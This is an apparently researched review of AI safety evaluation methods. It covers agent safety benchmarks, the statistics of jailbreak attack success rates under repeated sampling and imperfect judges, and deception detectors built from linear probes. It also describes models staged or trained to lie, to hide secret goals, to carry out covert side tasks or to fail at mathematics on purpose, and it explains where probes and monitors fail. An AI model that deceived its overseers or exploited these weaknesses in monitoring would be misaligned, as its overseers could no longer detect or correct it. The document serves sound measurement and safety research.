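Li, Fung and colleagues ran only four of the 40 agent benchmarks in their catalogue, on 12 models. Agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of the models, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so these were, if anything, slightly opposed, with an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks.

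This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it sounds, because the four cover three different risks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a target. A model could easily handle one of these risks well and another badly.

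Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same risk, so comparing them would have given convergent evidence. But 10 of the 12 models tied at zero on InjecAgent, so its scores barely distinguish the models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never followed the hidden instructions on InjecAgent but always followed them on AgentDojo.

Li, Fung and colleagues explain the AgentDojo result by saying that highly capable agents follow every instruction they see. They point out that the rankings were consistent across four of the benchmark's simulated workspaces. That is evidence of reliability, but a scoring error such as a reversed sign would produce equally consistent rankings. It would also change the strongest association in the study, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, from −0.53 to +0.53. Nothing in the paper establishes such an error, but anyone relying on those scores should rule it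 out first.

Small groups of models can also produce strong correlations by chance. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, which asks models to judge whether records of agents' actions are safe. The correlation between safety on AgentHarm and the share of safe records that models recognised as safe was −0.64 among seven models, but 0.02 among 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

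R-Judge's main score also rewards labelling every record unsafe, a problem that also affected the runtime monitors that rejected every image. The score is F1, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

### Safety scores and general capability

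In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues reported that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score. If so, a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The correlation alone doesn't show that a benchmark is invalid, though. A model needs some understanding to recognise a disguised request for a weapon, so scores on a good safety benchmark might also rise with capability.

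Desai and colleagues found some support for the claim. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks in their own group.

Desai and colleagues' clearest case is BBQ, a test of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (0.07 to 0.23), as an earlier study had suggested it would. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

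They report a similar result for DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, which seems to track knowledge. In that case, they noticed the pattern in their correlations and then tested it on the same data, so the p-value of 0.002 overstates the evidence.

Wang and colleagues found no such pattern across safety tests in general. They combined two tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA, into a capability score and correlated it with three other results. They later added newer models for the two safety tests:

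| Result | Correlation with capability | With more models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing ordinary customer-service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

More capable models were better at the ordinary tasks but not consistently safer. The two safety correlations are too uncertain to interpret closely, and both changes could be due to chance. The correlation also depends on the metric. On R-Judge, capability, measured by MMLU scores, correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with performance on the safe records alone.

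A lack of capability can also look like safety. AgentHarm counts an agent as safe on a harmful task if it tries the task and fails. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-worst GPQA score. It may have refused the tasks or been unable to complete them. Li, Fung and colleagues recommend comparing the safety of models that are equally good at harmless tasks, which would help separate these two explanations.

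The 2024 claim therefore seems right for some benchmarks, particularly those like BBQ that score whether a model finds the correct answer. It is less convincing for tests of what a model will or won't do.

### The benchmark makers' side

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks in companies or universities. Participants said they persistently had difficulty getting human raters to agree. One had worked on mental health, where even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree about what was harmful. His team held repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling to bring its experts closer to agreement.

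Some participants saw disagreement among raters as an obstacle because it makes a measure unreliable. Another saw it as part of the subject, because people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes, and she wanted benchmarks to represent the whole range of views. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different tests. Training raters until they agree works well if everyone has already accepted a definition. Otherwise, the training may only teach them the organisers' opinion, and the higher agreement would hide a dispute that the benchmark's users should know about.

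The participants still saw uses for a fixed public test, such as tracking progress, comparing companies, and holding developers to a standard they didn't set. Yet those working in industry didn't use published benchmarks to evaluate their own systems. They relied on users' logs and feedback and on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures, because they could keep adapting these methods. Only one of the five participants regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that any prompt he published would immediately enter developers' training data. The study can't establish how common these views are, because it had only five participants, recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts.

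Khan and Hadfield-Menell's rankings partly support the case for fixed tests. Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest of the 13 models in every ranked combination of prompts and scorer, and two of the abliterated models stayed among the four least safe. A model specialised for finance moved by up to nine places. A single benchmark can therefore identify a model that has lost most of its refusals, but it is a poor way to choose between two mid-ranked models.

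## Comparing attack success rates and counting rare failures (2023–2026)

Choosing between similar models is even harder when a test involves deliberate attacks. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, and readers compare the rates to decide which model is safer or which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons are unsound and that a larger sample wouldn't fix them.

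### What the rate estimates

Researchers test a model on a limited set of harmful requests to learn how it would respond to the many similar requests they didn't try. The attack success rate is therefore an estimate of an underlying probability. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing such rates. The underlying probabilities must be comparable, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its own probability. A medical trial would break the first condition if it compared three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one.

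Despite its name, the rate often counts requests instead of attempts. Suppose a team tries each of 100 requests 50 times, and the model complies at least once with 40 of them. The team may report a rate of 40% even if almost all of the 5,000 attempts failed. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N:

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 50 | At least one success in 392 |
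|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their new method and 31% for an established one, both against Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model from 2023. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method got 392 responses to each request, while the established method got one. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392. The new method may well be better, but we can't tell from these two figures. A fairer test would have given both methods the same number of attempts.

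### How much repetition achieves

Chouldechova and colleagues then measured the effect of repetition by itself. They used the same 49 settings as Huang and colleagues, which control how randomly a model picks its words. Under each setting, they gave the Llama 2 chat models 100 harmful requests and drew 49 responses to each. For the 13B model, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% under all the settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random.

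The single-attempt and best-of-49 success rates can diverge, depending on how success is spread across requests, which an average doesn't show. Suppose a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. Its rate is 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If it instead has a 20% chance of complying with each request on every attempt, the single-attempt rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

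Chouldechova and colleagues next examined a comparison of 17 attack methods by Chu and colleagues, who had counted the best of about 50 attempts for each method but allowed only one attempt for the unmodified requests. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the success rate had been 31% for the unmodified requests and 88% for the best method. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the unmodified requests 50 times, at a setting that made the model's outputs very random, they got 83%. They used a different judge, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable.

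Some of the 83% may also be false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, then for about 78% of requests it will flag at least one of 50 responses even if the model never complies. The experiment is still a good reason to give unmodified requests as many attempts as any new method gets, but it is weaker evidence that repetition produced harmful answers to 83% of the requests.

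Which attack method is better can also depend on the number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one method succeeded less often than another with a single attempt but more often with 15. The researchers assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution. Under this assumption, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), and they estimate α from a small number of attempts.

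For example, suppose 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts each and α is 0.3. With ten times as many attempts, the share that has not succeeded would shrink by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2, from 60% to about 30%, so the success rate would reach about 70%. In their tests, forecasts from 100 attempts missed the measured rate at 1,000 attempts by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. But the predicted rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase, so the formula would fail for a model that never complies with some requests. It also forecasts how often the judge will flag a success, including false alarms.

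### Harmless requests and mistaken judges

Even when two probabilities are comparable, the test may measure them badly. Some of the "harmful" requests in Chu and colleagues' set are harmless, such as a question about how adult websites' subscriptions work. The set has ten requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The reported success rate of over 80% in this category is therefore poor evidence that the models were unsafe.

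The judge is the other source of error. Let a be the true rate of failures, d the share of real failures that the judge detects, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Then:

Observed rate = d × a + f × (1 − a)

With a true rate of 5%, a judge that detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of safe responses gives 4.5% + 9.5% = 14%. About two-thirds of the responses it flags are safe. Solving the equation for a gives the correction:

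a = (observed rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

In this example, the formula gives (14% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%) = 5%, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both:

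| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real failures detected | 76% | 90% |
| Safe responses wrongly flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Observed failure rate | 46% | 60% |

B looks much less safe only because the judge is more likely to flag its responses. In one published study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%.

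### Checking judges against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with human raters on responses from models under attack. People rated 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly higher. Accuracy also varied with the model under attack. On responses to unmodified requests, one judge scored 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

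But the title overstates the problem. One judge had already flagged every response in the set, so the set left out the plain refusals that judges handle easily. The figures measure accuracy on difficult cases, and accuracy would probably be much higher on everything a model writes.

The same selection limits the researchers' correction. They multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In one comparison, this moved an attack that relied on many repeated attempts from first place to last. But multiplying by precision removes false alarms without adding back the failures that the judge missed. In the 5% example, precision is 4.5 ÷ 14, or 32%, and the corrected rate would be 4.5%. The shortfall is small there because the judge misses few failures. Its size in this study is unknown because people didn't label the responses that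 the first judge passed.

### When the correction fails

The full correction needs good estimates of d and f from responses that people have labelled. Suppose the researchers in the 5% example had estimated f from 100 safe responses, of which the judge flagged ten. The 95% confidence interval for f would run from about 5.5% to 17%. With an observed rate of 14%, the true failure rate could be anything from zero to about 10%. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the labelled set. They also show that when failures are rare, nearly all of that uncertainty comes from f, so it makes sense to label mostly safe responses.

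The correction also divides by d − f, so a poor judge magnifies any error. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 1.25 points if d − f is 0.8 and 10 points if d − f is 0.1.

Because labelling is expensive, researchers may want to estimate d and f once and reuse them for every model. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is right or wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that assumption on two models' answers to exam questions. On the biology questions, one judge's d − f was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. When Fiedler used shared error rates, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high apparent confidence. The questions tested knowledge rather than safety, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

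Fiedler recommends reporting d − f separately for each model. In simulations, a different correction was more stable with weak judges. It starts with the rate that people found in a labelled sample of the model's responses, then adjusts it according to the difference between the judge's rate on all the responses and its rate on that sample. The disadvantage is that every model needs its own labels.

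A judge's error rates on one set of responses may not hold on another. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models with 264 harmful requests, both as written and in disguised form. Its judge marked 11.08% of responses as unsafe without attacks and 18.65% with them. On a separate set of human-labelled responses, the same judge had missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those two error rates cannot both have held in the benchmark, because the judge would then have marked at least 37.9% of all responses as unsafe.

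These figures cannot all apply to the same kind of response. With a false-flag rate of 37.9%, even a perfectly safe model would score that much, twice the observed rate, and the correction would estimate the true failure rate at −42%. The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the labelled set, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals.

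Maple and colleagues warn against treating their unsafe rates as precise. They grade each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model. They expect this to cancel part of the error that all models share, but note that errors may differ between models. Even a judge with the same error rates for every model would distort the ratio. With the judge from the 5% example, true rates of 2% and 10% would be measured as 11.6% and 18%, so a fivefold difference would look like a factor of about 1.6.

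Human labels contain errors too. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers relabelled all 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and overturned 18 of the original labels. This improves the labels but inflates the judge's measured accuracy, because nobody rechecked the responses on which the judge and the first labeller agreed, and both may have been wrong about some of them.

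### What a clean result allows

With rare failures, the number of trials can matter more than the judge. Suppose a model shows no failures in 300 independent trials. To find the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, researchers look for the rate p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials are too few to show it.

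Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to eight published test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. The table shows how often a model with a given failure rate would produce a clean result:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
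| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

Finding no failures on 520 prompts is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks show nothing, because they can rule out common failures. Developers could publish the upper bound on the failure rate without running more tests.

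Comparing two models takes more data. A suite's statistical power is the chance that a significance test will detect a real difference between them. For models that fail on 1% and 0.5% of prompts, Kaur found that power ranged from 14.9% for the smallest suite (250 prompts) to 59.3% for the largest. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. These figures depend on the assumed failure rates and treat the two models' results as separate samples. Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number needed. Two of the eight suites don't test whether models give harmful answers. One mainly measures over-refusal, and the other is a multiple-choice knowledge test.

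### When trials are not independent

These calculations assume independent trials, but many test prompts are variations on a few templates. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. If no failures were observed, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

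Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a similar difficulty. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports a harmful response for four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, then between 0.24% (4 of 1,640) and 1.2% (20 of 1,640) of all responses were harmful. The card doesn't give the share of responses that were harmful, which is more relevant than the share of prompts because a user receives one response at a time.

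### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A model that refuses every prompt in a test might still comply with one of them once in 100 tries and with another once in a billion, but the test result would not show the difference. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such differences to predict failures on a larger scale. They estimated the probability of a harmful output for each test prompt, then extrapolated from the ten highest to the highest probability they would expect among many more prompts.

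Forecasts of misuse risk among 90,000 prompts, based on 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. This is useful for planning, but a forecast of 1% could mean a true risk anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across several sample sizes, the forecasting method underestimated the risk of the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful text, or a key word in it, because they could calculate this without sampling thousands of responses. This misses harmful answers that are worded differently. Their forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so they don't account for new kinds of requests.

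### Red teaming as a search for flaws

Many red teams look for flaws and don't try to estimate a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this work from their criticism because one example proves that a flaw exists. It doesn't matter how many attempts the team made or whether its requests were typical, as long as somebody verifies the failure. Developers can then investigate the flaw and try to fix it.

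The same example is weak evidence of how often the model fails, and it can even be evidence for a low rate. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model fails on 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and they see one failure in 520 independent trials. That result is about seven times as likely if the rate is 0.5%, because a rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average.

A red team's failure to find anything is harder to interpret because it depends on the team's skill. Kaur suggests trying the same procedure on a model known to have the flaw. As an illustration, if the procedure would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed search is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If it would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed search is only 1.5 times as likely. The success rate against acceptable models is especially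 hard to measure. When an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, the prompts count as one search rather than 100 independent trials.

A developer might reasonably delay a release because of one serious, verified failure. But finding one failure is less useful for choosing between models when a determined team can find one in every model. Deciding which model is safer then requires an estimate of how often each one fails and how serious those failures are.

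## Detectors of deception without reliable labels (2023–2026)

A person can usually tell from a model's response whether it contains the harmful material a red team asked for. Deception is harder to check because a lie and an honest mistake can have the same wording. They differ in what the model believes and is trying to achieve, so some researchers look for deception in the model's internal computations. Their detectors often get high scores, but each score depends on which test responses were labeled deceptive, and those labels are often doubtful.

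### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the network calculates a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If there were only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, values of 0.9 and 0.3 would score 1.5, and values of 0.2 and 0.8 would score −0.4. Training adjusts the weights so that examples labelled deceptive score high and examples labelled honest score low. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell used classifiers on activations to tell true statements from false ones, and others then tried to detect deception itself.

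The usual starting point for deception probes became a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), researchers place the same factual statement after two different instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. They record the model's activations partway through the statement, for instance at "The blue whale is the", before it becomes true or false. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. The label "deceptive" in this training data therefore means only that the instruction asked for deception.

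These probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported catching 96% of the deceptive responses in a role-play dataset with a false-positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) traced the 96% figure to a mismatch in the released code, which set the threshold for flagging a response from the scores of single tokens, although the probe scores a response by averaging across its tokens. With the threshold set on whole responses, recall fell to 73.2%.

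### Three reasons to doubt a label

Wrong labels can invalidate an evaluation even when its code is correct. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to accomplish something. They say a model has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behaviour. They argue that, by this standard, researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

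A trained reflex may look like strategic deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like an opossum that fools predators by instinctively playing dead than a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will think.

Role-play may be mistaken for deception, although an author who writes a lying character deceives nobody. One prompt in MASK, a test of honesty, casts the model as a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the president. The response from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro contained the required lie, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze between lines of dialogue, as a novel would.

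A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and ordinary questioning rarely got it to say otherwise. After the MASK prompts, inviting the model to stop role-playing almost always got it to change its answer. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, Gemini was honestly mistaken when it said "I am Qwen."

### One wrong answer, six explanations

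One of Smith and colleagues' cases comes from an early version of a dataset called Harm Pressure. The prompt asks a multiple-choice question about a modified virus. It adds that a correct answer will help the user to make a biological weapon, that a wrong answer will make the project fail, and that the model must reply with a single letter. The model gives a wrong letter. The dataset's rule labels this as deception if the model would answer correctly without the pressure, but there are other explanations:

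| Explanation | Why the model gives the wrong letter | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | It wants the user to believe a false answer | Say that the user will check the answer, and see whether the model adapts |
| Reflex | Training linked talk of weapons to unhelpful answers | Mention weapons in a harmless request |
| Role-play | It treats the scenario as fiction | Make the scenario more believable |
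| Obedience | The prompt rules out a refusal and hints at the answer it wants | Allow the model to refuse |
| Changed belief | The prompt altered which answer it takes to be right | Ask again in other words under the same prompt |
| Faulty answer key | Its answer is right | Have experts check the key |

Asking again under the same prompt is a weak test, because a model that is lying should repeat the lie.

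Smith and colleagues found some evidence for obedience. Gemma 3 27B, another Google model, often added a note telling the user that its letter was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal", which a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to do. The researchers suggest that Gemma would have refused if the prompt had let it, and chose a wrong letter as a compromise. But they also acknowledge that Gemma may have been trying to deceive the user and been unable to leave out its usual disclaimer.

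The answer key is also a concern. Cooney and colleagues used a model without safety refusals to check the key for a later version of the dataset. The model disagreed with the key on 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. The model makes mistakes too, but one would expect this pattern if some of the "lies" were correct answers.

### What the high scores measured

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, told models of different sizes to argue for either a right or a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, then tested whether probes could distinguish the two kinds of argument. They reported accuracy near chance for the smallest models, 70–80% for the larger ones and above 90% for larger models trained to reason.

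Here "deceptive" meant that the model had argued for a wrong answer because the researchers told it to. A probe could reach 90% accuracy by detecting that the argument contradicted what the model had learned, or that the task was to defend a weak position. The researchers removed the direction in the activations that the probe relied on, trained a new probe and repeated the process. In some models they could do this nearly 100 times before accuracy fell to chance. The label was evidently easy to recover, but any feature that always accompanied it would have been just as easy to recover. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for wrong arguments may not capture true deception.

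Natarajan and colleagues measured how much probe performance depends on the choice of instructions. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens used. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on the options tried. For example, the Gemma probes used only three layers, which limited how much variance the layer could explain.

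They conclude that the probes detect intent to deceive and that different kinds of deception need different probes. But the same result would appear if each probe had only learned to recognise its own instruction. Changing the instruction would then change what the probe measures, which is a problem of construct validity.

The standard pair's AUROC also varied between datasets, from 0.374, which is worse than chance, to 0.984. The highest score was for a game in which the model has to convince someone of a false identity, the setting that inspired Smith and colleagues' Qwen experiment. That score may therefore come from examples in which the model isn't lying.

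Choosing the best instruction pair for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but the researchers chose those pairs after seeing the scores. In a fairer test, they created 16 datasets, each for a known type of deception. The probe designed for a dataset's type beat the standard probe on 12 of them.

### When truth coincides with the expected answer

In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson answered truthfully in a situation that called for a lie, and the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe may have been tracking whether an answer fitted the role. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how training data can make truth and the expected answer impossible to tell apart.

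The study uses a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite:

| | Secret bit is 0 | Secret bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An ally asks | True answer 0, expected answer 0 | True answer 1, expected answer 1 |
| A rival asks | True answer 0, expected answer 1 | True answer 1, expected answer 0 |

Suppose researchers train a "truth probe" only on conversations with allies, where they trust the model to be honest. The true answer and the expected answer are always the same in these conversations, so the labels can't determine which one the probe has learned. The two answers are always opposite in conversations with rivals, so if the probe's AUROC for the true answer there is *a*, its AUROC for the expected answer must be 1 − *a*.

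Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals on every trial, so its answer to rivals was always the expected one. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth or learned to hide it from the probe.

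The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the bit was stated in the prompt, so the probe may have detected a leftover copy of the input. Still, the result shows that a below-chance score doesn't prove that the model no longer represents the truth. The remedy also requires labelled lies, which researchers won't have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found similar problems in eight earlier probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They collected true answers from models acting as ordinary assistants and false ones from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther, so the system prompt, which sets the role, predicted the label perfectly. To remove this confounder, they placed both answers under the character's prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of one version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.862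 to 0.438, but two other probes stayed close to 0.9.

A true answer to a flat-earther's prompt also disobeys the prompt, so obedience was tested separately. In one example, the model must give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]". Seven of the eight probes ranked the true answers below the false ones. The other scored 0.956, but it had ranked answers backwards in the first test.

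Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer incorrectly, so that the true answer was no longer always the obedient one. It scored 0.976 when both answers were given under the character's prompt. They had designed it to pass the obedience test, so its perfect score on that test is not very informative. On another model, an older probe passed all their tests for confounders but scored only 0.171 under the characters' prompts, so at least one confounder probably remains unidentified.

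### Detecting falsehood instead of intent

Researchers can avoid judging a model's motives by looking for statements that it believes to be false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Telling FIBS* to build a dataset of 163,016 transcripts. They accept that a model believes something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Their training examples mostly rely on evidence in the conversation, as when an assistant misreports a result that appears a few lines earlier.

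The researchers tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an agent does an ordinary job and, in some runs, also has secret instructions to do something the user didn't ask for. The probes' best AUROC was 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language-model monitor that read the agent's actions without its reasoning. A step counted as positive if it served the secret task, which people can check without a theory of belief. Only some runs contained secret instructions, so a probe might have detected the instructions rather than the steps that carried them out. The researchers partly guarded against this by counting steps in those runs as negative until the agent began the secret task.

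A falsehood detector doesn't cover true statements chosen to mislead. To label examples for it, researchers still have to decide whether a character's lines in a role-play count as false statements, and whether a prompt has changed the model's belief.

### Written reasoning as a label

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing it, few people would dispute labelling its denial deceptive. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models but incomplete. A model that deceives without writing down its intention would be labelled honest, so a detector that recognised only written intentions would get a perfect score even if it missed every other lie. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

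The choice of label can also favour one detector over another. Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that were evident in the model's reasoning, then found that a language model reading that reasoning was the best detector, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. They say this result is partly an artefact of how they chose the examples.

### Models trained to lie

To know the correct labels in advance, researchers also train models to have a secret and deny it. But this training may only teach the models to say certain words. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

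They therefore trained 13 models of their own and looked for signs of the belief in new situations. A model trained to believe that its user is a woman had to translate a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Models with a secret about gender behaved as intended in 60% of such cases with one base model and 78% with a newer one. Detectors did much worse on the trained liars than on models that a prompt had told to lie:

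| Detector | Balanced accuracy: told to lie | Trained to lie | AUROC: told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC stayed well above chance. Part of the drop therefore came from the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations.

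Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in all such tests. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first detect the belief it denies, which is itself a kind of lie detection. The test set can therefore contain only lies that some method already catches.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their probes on seven of these models and one of their own. The median AUROC was 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 2% the median recall was only 40%. The simpler method of asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of its possible replies did about as well.

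The researchers' own model promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers and denies doing so. It has no such goal with free customers, so the same denial is true. The probe separated the enterprise lies from the model's honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997. The AUROC for the free-tier denials was 0.745. It should have been about 0.5 if the probe responded only to lies, so the subject of the question probably affected the probe's scores. Still, at the threshold that caught 94% of the lies, the probe flagged only 2% of the true denials.

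The probe's lowest AUROC, 0.63, was on a model trained to fail at mathematics in English. The researchers suspect that this model doesn't believe it has the secret goal, partly because the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but researchers who question labels only when a detector fails will make the detector look better than it is.

### Deception that nobody staged

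Naturally occurring cases of apparent deception avoid artificial prompts, and agents' actions can reveal beliefs that contradict what they say. But Smith and colleagues warn that these cases have more possible explanations than staged ones, and that current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings.

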